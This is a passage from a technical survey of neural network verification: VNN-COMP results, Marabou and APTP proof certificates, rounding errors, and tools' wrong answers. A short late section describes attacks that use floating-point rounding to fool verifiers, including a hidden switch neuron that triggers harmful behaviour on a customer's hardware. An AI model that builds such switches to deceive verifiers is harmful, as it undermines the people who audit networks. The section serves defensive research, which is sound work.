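| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | – | – | 28 + 4 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | 0 + 47 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 | – |
| Multimodal "smart turn" | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Score, all six benchmarks | 600.0 | 574.0 | 478.0 | 271.3 | 178.0 | 158.0 |

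α,β-CROWN answered all 200 of the new queries in the format's first year. This is strong evidence that bound propagation on GPUs can handle properties of several networks, though half of the queries were poor tests of proof. All 50 monotonicity queries and all 50 "smart turn" queries had counterexamples, so nobody had to prove that a network was monotonic. The isomorphic benchmark was the hardest for the other tools. PyRAT, whose zonotopes can track how two networks vary together, proved 40 of its properties but found none of the four counterexamples.

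In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries and found 16 counterexamples, while vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have reported a proof on at least one query where the others reported a counterexample, yet the organisers penalised none of them. The disputed counterexample probably violated the property being checked only within the permitted rounding tolerance.

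Marabou didn't enter, but in principle it can express the two ACAS Xu benchmarks, because a user can load several networks and link their variables. The nonlinear benchmark would be harder if its conditions multiply variables, since Marabou can only approximate products.

### How much of the advantage remains

For piecewise-linear networks, the three families can in principle answer the same questions, because any combination of "and", "or" and linear conditions can be encoded with 0-or-1 variables or a few extra ReLUs. Marabou is still more convenient. An engineer with an unusual network can write its constraints directly in Python, without building an artificial network and explaining to an auditor why it is equivalent to the real one. That can save days of work and remove a source of mistakes, but only helps if Marabou can solve the query.

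Marabou might also be faster on queries with many clauses, because it searches the clauses and the ReLUs together. This could be tested by raising the number of clauses on one network from one to twenty or more, and timing Marabou against a MILP solver and a GPU tool with the clauses built in as ReLUs. The competition has never run such a test. SAT ReLU comes closest, since its formulas vary in length, but Ladner and colleagues report how many problems each tool solved without relating the times to the number of clauses, and Marabou wasn't among the tools. The figure of 59,049 therefore shows how large a careless expansion can get, but is little evidence of how much an SMT solver would outperform a rival with a good encoding.

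## Proofs that a separate program can check

A sat answer needs no separate proof, because anyone can run the counterexample through the network. An unsat answer comes with no counterexample, so without further evidence the user has to trust a large and complicated program. Marabou can produce a proof certificate for an unsat answer, which a much simpler program can check. This used to be a clear advantage of the SMT design. GPU verifiers can now produce certificates too, although theirs take more work to check.

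In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) added certificates to Marabou. They knew of no other neural network verifier that had them at the time. They point out that certificates may not always be short. Every sat answer has a short proof, but if every unsat answer had one too, NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem in computer science, and short proofs for every unsat answer may well be impossible.

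### A certificate for the two-neuron network

Marabou's certificate is a tree that copies the search. Each branching point records a case split, and each leaf contains evidence that the linear constraints of that case have no solution. In the two-neuron example, these constraints include five equations:

x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0

x₁ − x₂ − z₂ = 0

a₁ + a₂ − y = 0

a₁ − z₁ − s₁ = 0

a₂ − z₂ − s₂ = 0

As before, s is the extra variable that Marabou adds for each ReLU. The remaining constraints are bounds: x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, y is at least 2.5, and neither a nor s can be negative. A split changes only the bounds, setting s ≤ 0 if the neuron is active and a ≤ 0 if it is inactive.

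Take the leaf where both neurons are active. Multiply the five equations by −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1 and add them up. Most of the variables cancel, which leaves

y − 2x₁ − s₁ − s₂ = 0.

Both s₁ and s₂ are 0 here, so y − 2x₁ = 0. But y is at least 2.5 and x₁ is at most 1, so y − 2x₁ is at least 0.5, a contradiction. The certificate for this leaf consists only of the five multipliers.

In general, write the equations as AV = 0, where V lists the variables and each variable vᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. A vector of multipliers w combines the equations into one, c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ = 0. The smallest value its left side can take is

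(sum of cᵢlᵢ over the positive cᵢ) + (sum of cᵢuᵢ over the negative cᵢ).

If this is above zero, the constraints have no solution. The Farkas lemma guarantees the converse: whenever the constraints have no solution, some vector w shows it in this way. (The papers on Marabou reverse the signs and look for a left side that is always negative.)

Simplex finds w without extra searching. It adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation in its table is a combination of the original ones. Marabou keeps track of the multipliers and, when an equation contradicts the bounds, writes that equation's multipliers into the leaf as w.

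In the leaf where the first neuron is inactive, a₁ is 0, so the third equation gives y = a₂. To contradict y ≥ 2.5, the proof also needs the bound a₂ ≤ 2. The second equation implies z₂ ≤ 2, and a ReLU whose input is at most 2 can't output more than 2. Multipliers can't express this last step because the ReLU isn't linear. Marabou stores the step as a *lemma*, which consists of the multipliers that prove z₂ ≤ 2 and the name of the rule that turns this into a₂ ≤ 2. All leaves below the lemma in the tree can use it.

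The full certificate has three leaves:

| Leaf | Multipliers | Combined equation | Smallest left side |
|---|---|---|---|
| First inactive | 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 | y − a₁ − a₂ = 0 | 2.5 − 0 − 2 = 0.5 |
| Both active | −1, −1, −1, 1, 1 | y − 2x₁ − s₁ − s₂ = 0 | 2.5 − 2 − 0 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Only the first active | −1, 0, −1, 1, 0 | y − x₁ − x₂ − s₁ − a₂ = 0 | 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 0 − 0 = 0.5 |

The checker goes through the tree from the root:

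1. It confirms that the constraints at the root match the query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the branches are the two phases of one ReLU, so that no case is missing.
3. For each lemma, it checks the multipliers and confirms that the rule is on an agreed list.
4. At each leaf, it combines the equations and confirms that the bounds rule out the result.

None of these steps involves a search, or even a division, which makes the checker less prone to rounding errors than the solver.

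Simplex may tighten bounds thousands of times during a run, and storing a proof of every new bound would use too much memory. Marabou therefore keeps one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When it derives a bound from other derived bounds, it combines their vectors, so the new vector always records how to derive the bound from those at the start of the case. With n variables and m equations, the memory needed is proportional to n × m, however many bounds Marabou derives.

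### What the first certificates cost

Isac and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou found 113 to be unsat. The certificates had 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves and fully accepted 97 of the 113 certificates. The team then ran cvc5, a general SMT solver that uses exact arithmetic, on the 77 rejected leaves. It confirmed that all were unsat, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right although some of its multipliers were wrong.

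cvc5 seems useful as a backup to a fast solver, because it can settle the few small cases where the fast solver's arithmetic is unreliable. In later tests with a two-hour limit, it solved no ACAS Xu queries by itself.

Recording the certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than solving the queries. However, the team had switched off the bound-propagation methods that the proof module didn't support, so the 5.7% probably includes only the time spent recording, not the extra time spent searching with looser bounds.

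Later results suggest that the second drawback is much larger. In the PICID experiments, proof-producing Marabou solved 127 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with 90 minutes allowed for each. In the 2024 competition, Marabou without proofs solved 179 of 186, with about two minutes allowed per query on 64 virtual CPUs. This amounts to at most about two hours of processor time per query, so the extra processors alone probably don't explain the difference. The two versions may differ in other ways too, so this comparison is rough.

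### Verified checkers and shorter proofs

The original checker, like Marabou, was written in C++ and could contain bugs or make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) was a first step towards a more reliable one. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues then rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to show that the checker is correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024).

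This is the only formally verified checker for neural network proofs that the PICID team knows of. It doesn't support some basic optimisations that verifiers use, so it works only with a slow version of Marabou and on small networks.

Proofs can also be larger than necessary, because Marabou records each lemma when it derives it, even if no leaf ends up using it. In the example, it could record a₁ ≤ 2 as well as a₂ ≤ 2, although no leaf in the table uses the bound on a₁. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* removes such lemmas by working backwards. Whenever Marabou closes a leaf, the method finds the lemmas that produced the bounds used by the leaf's multipliers, then repeats the process for each of these lemmas. It then tries to make each step depend on fewer lemmas. The best version reduced proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, depending on the benchmark,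 and made verification 7% to 20% slower.

PICID uses the same analysis to learn clauses, so finding a short proof also speeds up the search, and each learned clause comes with its own proof.

PICID also writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, so users can check them with Carcara, which was developed independently of the Marabou team and computes with arbitrary precision. Carcara isn't formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID. Other software can translate Alethe proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle. Unsat queries were 1.2 to 1.6 times slower on average with Alethe proofs than with proofs in Marabou's own format.

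Isac and colleagues tested PICID on four sets of networks with 64 to 1,024 neurons. The table breaks down its unsat answers from the runs without parallel search. A proof has a hole if PICID detected that some multipliers didn't work and marked the step as unproved.

| Benchmark | Unsat answers | Valid proofs | With holes | Invalid | No proof | Mean solving time | Mean checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
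| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 631 s | 503 s |
| cersyve | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 128 s | 45 s |
| safenlp | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 165 s | 67 s |
| mnist_fc | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 367 s | 18 s |

Carcara accepted 500 of the 504 proofs that PICID produced, or 99.2%. One of the other four was for a query that PICID wrongly answered unsat, and the holes in that proof marked the cases that could have caused the error. PICID produced no proof for 54 of its 558 unsat answers, nearly 10%, because Marabou's preprocessing settled those queries before the search began and the proofs don't cover preprocessing.

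### What proof mode leaves out

Marabou's certificates do not cover preprocessing, which simplifies the query and tightens its bounds before solving. In the two-neuron example, preprocessing would probably find a₂ ≤ 2, and the certificate would then rely on this bound without a proof of it. A bug in preprocessing could therefore lead to a wrong answer with a valid certificate. Isac and colleagues plan to produce proofs for this step and note that doing so has been difficult for SMT solvers in general.

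Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that proof mode worked with only some of Marabou's features. PICID has since removed one restriction by adding parallel search, which standard Marabou still can't combine with proofs. Several others remain:

- PICID doesn't use symbolic bound propagation.
- PICID supports only ReLU networks. An extension to other piecewise-linear functions should be straightforward, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid will need new proof rules.
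- PICID can't yet handle disjunctions directly, although Marabou's own certificates can include them.
- The proof module follows Marabou's own search, so it has no steps to record when the `--milp` mode passes the query to Gurobi.

The first restriction affects speed the most, because fast bounds account for much of the gap between Marabou and its rivals. A user who wants a certificate has to give up the bound computation in Marabou that is most like theirs.

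*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a way to get certificates for larger networks. The verifier replaces the network with a smaller one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the smaller network satisfies the property, so does the original. The certificate has two parts, one proving that the smaller network satisfies the property and one proving that the replacement was valid.

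The paper builds the smaller network with CORA, which removes a group of neurons with similar bounds and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. In the two-neuron example, each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, so removing both leaves only the bound 0 ≤ y ≤ 4. This rules out y ≥ 4.5 but not y ≥ 2.5. When the bound is too loose, as in the second case, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. It writes a certificate only after an unsat answer, so any fast verifier can run the earlier attempts. The idea is promising because a smaller network should need fewer splits, but the work is preliminary and the paper leaves evaluation for later.

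### Proof trees from GPU verifiers

In 2025, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer showed in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that certificates don't depend on simplex. Every verifier that splits on ReLUs searches a tree, and they defined a common format, APTP, for recording this tree. They added support for APTP to NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN and Marabou.

An APTP proof lists the neuron phases at each leaf and nothing else. For the two-neuron network, it would say:

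- the first neuron is inactive; or
- both are active; or
- the first is active and the second is inactive.

The checker confirms that these cases cover every possibility. It then builds a MILP for each leaf from the network, the query and the listed phases, and uses Gurobi to check whether the MILP has a solution. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier closed the leaf, so the verifier can keep its fast bounds, cuts and other optimisations. This is a major advantage over Marabou's certificates, which need a proof rule for every technique.

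The disadvantage of an APTP proof is that it records how the verifier divided the problem but not why each leaf is impossible, so the checker has to work that out itself. If a verifier proved a property without splitting, the proof would have a single leaf, and Gurobi would have to solve the whole query again.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* describes three ways to reduce this work. The checker first looks for neurons that are stable throughout the input region, which need no 0-or-1 variables. After confirming that a leaf is impossible, it checks the parent case, and if that is also impossible, it skips the leaf's sibling. It can also check leaves in parallel. The first two methods together raised the number of problems solved by 46%.

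The tests used 400 robustness properties of 16 networks with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. Verification and checking together had to finish within 1,000 seconds. NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 problems, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70, only one of which involved a convolutional network. Much of this difference must come from the verifiers rather than the checkers, since NeuralSAT had a GPU and Marabou is slow on convolutional networks.

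A better test of the checkers used 54 problems that Marabou had solved. The slowest check took 785 seconds with Marabou's checker and 38 seconds with the APTP checker. Solving a leaf again can evidently be faster than reading a long proof about it, at least when Gurobi solves it.

Of the two GPU verifiers, NeuralSAT produced proofs with an average of 95 leaves and about 600 undecided neurons per leaf, while α,β-CROWN's proofs averaged 230 leaves and about 410 undecided neurons per leaf. The checker certified between 93.7% and 99.4% of the proofs across different settings of the two tools.

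The results on ACAS Xu are very different. Duong and colleagues left ACAS Xu out of their tests because the networks have so few inputs that verifiers can solve the queries without splitting on neurons. The PICID team did test it, with these results for unsat answers:

| Tool | Unsat answers | Valid proofs | Check ran out of time or memory | No proof | Mean checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
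| Marabou with Alethe proofs | 82 | 82 | 0 | 0 | 395 s |
| PICID | 95 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 503 s |
| PICID, 16 cores | 110 | 98 | 11 | 0 | 1,014 s |
| NeuralSAT | 135 | 58 | 22 | 55 | 2,816 s |

NeuralSAT proved the most properties, but PICID produced more proofs that passed checking. Each PICID version also produced one proof with a hole. PICID's parallel search made checking slower, probably because its threads don't share lemmas and so prove similar ones several times.

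Each team did better on the benchmarks it had chosen, and both results are plausible. APTP suits image networks, where the verifier makes a moderate number of splits on neurons, while Marabou's certificates suit small controllers that need a great many splits. Engineers are also most likely to want certificates for safety-critical uses such as collision avoidance. GPU tools often split the input region on small controllers, so their certificates would have to list input boxes as well as neuron phases.

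Users also have to trust different things in the two approaches. The APTP checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 each for NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Duong and colleagues tested a simplified version with a program that explores many possible execution paths, but they assumed that Gurobi was correct. Isac and colleagues object that Gurobi uses rounded arithmetic, so the check may suffer from the same errors as the original answer. Duong and colleagues reply that checkers normally rely on a few trusted programs and that users could run several solvers. Running several would help against bugs in one solver, but less against a problem that is numerically difficult for all of them.

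### Certificates from bound propagation

α,β-CROWN could provide much more detailed evidence than the APTP format stores. When it closes a leaf, it has already found slopes α and multipliers β that give a sufficient bound. A checker that knows these numbers can repeat the calculation once, in exact arithmetic, without searching or calling Gurobi. It only has to confirm that every α lies between 0 and 1, that no β is negative, and that the final bound is good enough. Rounding errors in the numbers themselves do no harm, because any permitted values give a valid bound.

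In the two-neuron example, the bound for the leaf where the first neuron is inactive was y ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2. To confirm it, the checker must also verify that z₂ lies between −2 and 2, because the first inequality depends on these limits. In a deep network, it must check such limits for every unstable neuron, and each may require its own slopes.

Storage could also be a problem. β-CROWN explored 208,000 branches per property on the Base network, and roughly half of them would be leaves. With 1,000 numbers per leaf, the certificate would contain about 100 million numbers. The verifier could save space by storing one set of intermediate bounds for the whole tree, as it already does during the search.

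Researchers have begun to build proof checkers for neural network verifiers. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. An external verifier supplies bounds or certificates, and Lean checks them against that definition. The system covers CROWN, α-CROWN and β-CROWN. Lean can also compute the bounds itself, but only for small demonstration networks. There is still little evidence about how well such certificates work for large image classifiers whose proof trees have thousands of leaves.

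MILP solvers could in principle produce certificates as well. They discard a case when its linear program has no solution or its bound is too low, and either way a vector of multipliers can prove that the case can be discarded. A certificate for a whole MILP search would also have to justify each cut and each simplification the solver made before branching. Marabou has the same difficulty with preprocessing.

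A more ambitious alternative is to prove the verifier itself correct, so that its answers need no certificates. Isac and colleagues mention Rocq-NN-Roll, a verifier built and proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq, but it can handle only networks with a few neurons. For now, checking each answer from a fast but unproved verifier seems much more practical.

### Why the competition doesn't require proofs yet

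Mandatory unsat proofs are still only a longer-term goal for the VNN-COMP organisers, and checking them would take a lot of computing time. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties in the 2026 competition. Checking that many proofs would take more than 11 days on a single thread if each took as long as PICID's proofs on ACAS Xu. The organisers could run the checks in parallel or check a random sample, but they would also have to choose a proof format. Requiring Alethe proofs would exclude most current entrants. APTP would be easier for the GPU tools to adopt, but the results would then depend on Gurobi.

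## Rounding errors and wrong answers

Without a certificate, a user who gets an unsat answer has to trust the verifier's calculations. The word "exact" has two meanings when people apply it to simplex, so it may offer less reassurance than it seems to.

Complete verifiers in all three families aim to be exact in the sense that they leave no case undecided because a relaxation is too loose. "Exact" can also mean computing without rounding, which none of the fast tools do during their search. A method can be exact in one sense but not the other. For example, the triangle relaxation of the two-neuron network is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5 even with exact fractions, while Marabou and α,β-CROWN can both prove it with rounded numbers.

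Rounding can cause wrong answers in every family of verifier. In the known cases, though, ordinary bugs seem to have done more damage.

### Rounded numbers in all three families

α,β-CROWN computes with 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues. A 32-bit number holds about 7 significant digits and a 64-bit number about 16. Gurobi and Marabou's simplex engine use 64-bit numbers.

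A tiny rounding error can make a bound wrong. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to bound the sum of two neurons that can each reach 1/3. It stores 0.333 for each and gets an upper limit of 0.666, although the true maximum is about 0.6667. The verifier could then wrongly certify that the sum never exceeds 0.6665. A safer program rounds upper limits up and lower limits down, which makes its bounds slightly looser but never wrong. In this example, it gets 0.334 + 0.334 = 0.668.

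Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness". PyRAT ran on CPUs in 2024 and 2025, and a program can easily change the rounding direction on a CPU. α,β-CROWN relies on PyTorch, which rounds each result to the nearest floating-point number.

Rounding is most likely to cause a wrong answer when a bound only just proves the property. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation adds a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a sum of 1,000 terms can be off by up to about 0.006%. A user can leave a margin by proving a slightly stronger property, such as y ≤ 2.49 instead of y ≤ 2.5.

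Simplex is more exposed to rounding errors than bound propagation in one respect. Each pivot updates the table the previous pivot produced, so errors can build up over thousands of steps. Dividing by a small pivot makes them worse, since a pivot of 0.001 multiplies an existing error by 1,000. Reluplex therefore checked its current values against the original equations from time to time, and rebuilt the table if the mismatch was too large. In bound propagation, errors grow with the depth of the network, but each new calculation starts from the network's weights.

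MILP solvers also accept small violations by design. By default, Gurobi lets a solution break a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a value within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number as whole. In the constraint a ≤ uδ, a δ of 0.00001 counts as 0 but lets an "inactive" neuron output up to 0.00001u. This is harmless when u is 2, but when u is 10,000 the output can reach 0.1. These errors usually produce false counterexamples, which are easy to detect by running the network, but a false report that no solution exists is much harder to notice.

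A solver could avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but the numerators and denominators can become very long. Each value in a simplex solution is a ratio of two determinants. For ACAS Xu, the equations include 300 rows of weights with about 24 significant bits each, so a determinant could have around 300 × 24 = 7,200 bits, or more than 2,000 digits. Most would be shorter, but even simple arithmetic on such numbers is far slower than a processor's built-in operations. The general SMT solver cvc5, which uses exact arithmetic, could settle single leaves of Marabou's ACAS Xu proofs but could not settle any whole query. Some of that failure must be because cvc5 lacks specialised methods for neural networks, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of exact arithmetic.

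### Marabou's rejected answers

In the 2024 competition, the organisers marked 403 of Marabou's answers as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One was on ACAS Xu and the other 402 were on safenlp, whose networks have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs. Those 402 were 37% of the 1,077 answers Marabou gave on safenlp.

The results don't include the cause, but they narrow it down. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safenlp queries, with 659 counterexamples and 421 proofs. Marabou gave valid counterexamples for 375 of the 659, so at most 284 of its 402 rejected answers can concern properties that fail. At least 118 must therefore concern properties that hold, for which unsat would have been correct. On those queries, Marabou must have answered sat and supplied an invalid counterexample or none at all.

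Some of these queries were easy. For at least five of them, the running times listed by Brix and colleagues show that all six other tools entered in the benchmark proved the property, with nnenum taking about 1.2 seconds. Rounding is unlikely to explain Marabou's errors on such queries, because properties this easy to prove usually hold by a comfortable margin. A bug in how Marabou's entry read the queries or wrote its counterexamples seems more plausible.

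The other 281 to 284 rejected answers concern queries that do have counterexamples. Marabou may have wrongly answered unsat on these, or answered sat with an invalid input. The second explanation is simpler because the same bug could then account for all 402, but the penalties alone can't confirm it. Missing output values didn't cause the rejections, since the organisers ignored the outputs in every tool's counterexample files and recalculated them from the inputs.

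Without the penalties, Marabou's 675 correct answers on safenlp would have added 62.5 points to its score, too few to change its ranking. The errors matter more to users than to the ranking, because more than a third of Marabou's answers on a very small network were unusable.

An earlier error was more dangerous because it produced false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) notes that Marabou's 2023 entry reported a proof for every property in the vision transformer benchmark. α,β-CROWN had the best result on the same benchmark a year later, and it proved only 84 of the 200 properties.

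Brix and colleagues explain that Marabou's entry first propagated bounds and then passed the query to Gurobi, which could return "infeasible" for queries that had counterexamples. Marabou's simplex engine therefore doesn't seem to have caused this error. These networks contain softmax and products of variables, so the problem wasn't a linear program with a few 0-or-1 variables. Marabou's developers were still looking for a fix when the 2024 report came out, and their 2024 entry didn't support these networks.

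### Wrong answers from the other tools

The table shows how many answers the organisers counted as wrong in the regular track.

| Tool | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 403 | not entered |
| NeuralSAT | 281 | 94 |
| nnenum | 2 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 |
| vibecheck | not entered | 0 |

These counts mix serious errors with trivial ones. In 2024, output formatting errors caused NeuralSAT's 281 penalties and 101 penalties for CORA. Brix and colleagues planned to score format errors as zero in future rather than as wrong answers. In 2026, the rejected answers made up about 4% of nnenum's total and 3% of NeuralSAT's, compared with one in 3,165 for α,β-CROWN.

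A low error count is reassuring only if someone could have caught the errors. To expose false proofs that would otherwise go unnoticed, Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench, a benchmark of 26 small networks in which they planted 206 counterexamples. Two members of the team led the development of α,β-CROWN.

To plant a counterexample, they picked an input near a corner of the permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it while resisting attacks everywhere else in the region. These two aims conflict because resisting a new attack can undo resistance to older ones, so the training reused the attacks from the last 300 rounds. They then ran AutoAttack and another strong attack with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that both attacks missed. In the two networks they examined, the planted inputs lay within about 0.001 of inputs that the network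 classified correctly, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

Each network also came with ten ordinary queries, so developers couldn't assume that every query had a counterexample. The table gives the number of planted counterexamples for which each tool wrongly reported a proof, calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | False proofs | Counterexamples tested |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
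| α,β-CROWN, splitting the input region | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting the input region | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

All the false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in the average-pooling code of auto_LiRPA, the library they share. An average-pooling layer slides a window over the image and replaces the values inside it with their mean. The code handled only windows that move by their own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped. The developers have since fixed the bug. Because the two verifiers share code, their agreement on a result is weaker evidence than agreement between independent verifiers would be.

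Marabou's 29 false proofs involved the vision transformers and one network with the tanh activation function. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how it used Gurobi's quadratic solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause remained unknown.

The 2024 version did much better. It gave no false proofs, yet it still proved 45% of the properties in the ordinary queries for networks with one convolutional layer, as many as α,β-CROWN. PyRAT also gave no false proofs but proved only 25%. Neither the 2024 version nor PyRAT could read the vision transformers, which contain the other 20 counterexamples. This result from the 2024 version makes it somewhat less likely that the safenlp penalties came from false proofs.

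Bugs can also appear when researchers use a tool for an unusual task. In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. They found that auto_LiRPA reported proofs for some images even though other programs had found counterexamples.

The cause was a hidden assumption that every input lies between 0 and 1. Engineers often rescale images before passing them to a network, so a pixel might range from −0.4 to 2.8. If a pixel's current value is 0.5, an attacker can raise it by 2.3, but auto_LiRPA would allow for a rise of only 0.5. Deng and colleagues stress that the error is in the implementation and the method itself is sound. The faulty code applies to attacks on a limited number of pixels, not to the boxes of inputs in ordinary robustness queries.

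### When a counterexample depends on the computer

Running a counterexample through the network usually settles a disagreement between tools. But if the output is very close to the limit, the result can depend on the computer. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* explains that rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Processors and software libraries add up a neuron's inputs in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs.

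This caused trouble in the 2025 competition. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that some inputs broke the property on one machine but not on another. The organisers published results both with no tolerance and with a small tolerance. Only NNV and nnenum changed rank between the two, swapping fifth and sixth place.

Before 2026, the organisers allowed counterexamples to miss the specified limits by a small amount. This allowed for rounding errors but also changed the problem being solved. In the two-neuron example, y can't exceed 2, so the query y ≥ 2.0001 is unsat. But if inputs may fall outside the region by 0.0001, x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 1 give y = 2.0002. Under the old rules, the organisers could accept both this counterexample and a proof that the query is unsat.

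The 2026 rules treat inputs and outputs differently:

- The input must lie inside the region, with no tolerance. The example above therefore fails.
- The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime, on the CPU of the machine type that the team chose.
- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and the organisers can penalise tools that answered unsat.
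- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but nobody loses points for answering unsat.

If a query requires y ≥ 2.00005, the input (1, 1) falls under the last rule because it gives y = 2. Two contradictory answers can therefore still earn full points in 2026, but a tool with a correct proof no longer risks a penalty because of a counterexample that works only within the tolerance.

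Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference program rounds too. Its output is reproducible but may differ from what the network would compute with real numbers. For an input extremely close to the limit, no program gives a verdict that holds on every machine.

### A proof about a different network

Rounding also affects proofs. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds its results, so a property proved for the function may not hold for the program.

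A small example shows how large the difference can be. Take the network

y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216,

with x between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y ≥ 0.6 whenever x ≥ 0.6. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so adding x changes nothing and y is always 0. In 64-bit arithmetic, y is almost exactly x. Somebody who wanted to deceive a verifier could use such a neuron as a switch that turns on harmful behaviour only on the customer's hardware.

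Jia and Rinard showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021) that attackers can exploit rounding errors. In one attack, they looked for images that a complete MILP verifier could only just prove robust, then searched near the limit of what it could prove for inputs that the running network misclassified. In another, they designed a network's structure and weights so that an incomplete verifier gave a wrong result. The first attack is more worrying for honest users because it works on an unmodified network, though only near that limit.

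In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the precision and order of operations on the machine where they run, and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argued that rounding bounds outwards only guarantees bounds on the real-number function, and that the deployed program's rounding errors can carry its output outside them. PyRAT's careful arithmetic therefore protects against the verifier's own rounding errors, but doesn't automatically cover those of the deployed program.

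Networks with such extreme weights are unlikely to arise from ordinary training. The attacks matter most when the person asking for a proof, such as a regulator, doesn't trust the network's supplier.

### Whether SMT verifiers reason more exactly

In its normal mode, Marabou shouldn't be considered more exact than its rivals, because it also uses rounded numbers and its complete search covers the same cases. Competition results don't suggest that it is more exact either, but they also don't show that simplex is unreliable. Marabou's known false proofs on vision transformers came from Gurobi, and its safenlp errors look more like a bug than an arithmetic failure.

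The case for simplex is stronger when a separate program checks Marabou's certificates in exact arithmetic, because rounding errors in the search then can't make the final answer wrong. But certificates couldn't have caught the error on vision transformers, which arose in Gurobi. Exact checking also isn't unique to simplex.

Even an exactly checked certificate proves a property of the real-number function, whose output can differ from that of the floating-point program. To cover the program, an engineer can calculate a limit e on this difference and prove y ≤ 2.5 − e instead of y ≤ 2.5. This is realistic for a small controller such as an ACAS Xu network. Each neuron in its later layers adds up only 50 products, so in 32-bit arithmetic the relative rounding error is about 3 parts in a million per layer, before later layers amplify it. The limit has to hold for every order of additions that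 the aircraft's hardware might use. For a large image classifier, a limit that covers every case may be larger than the margin by which the property holds.
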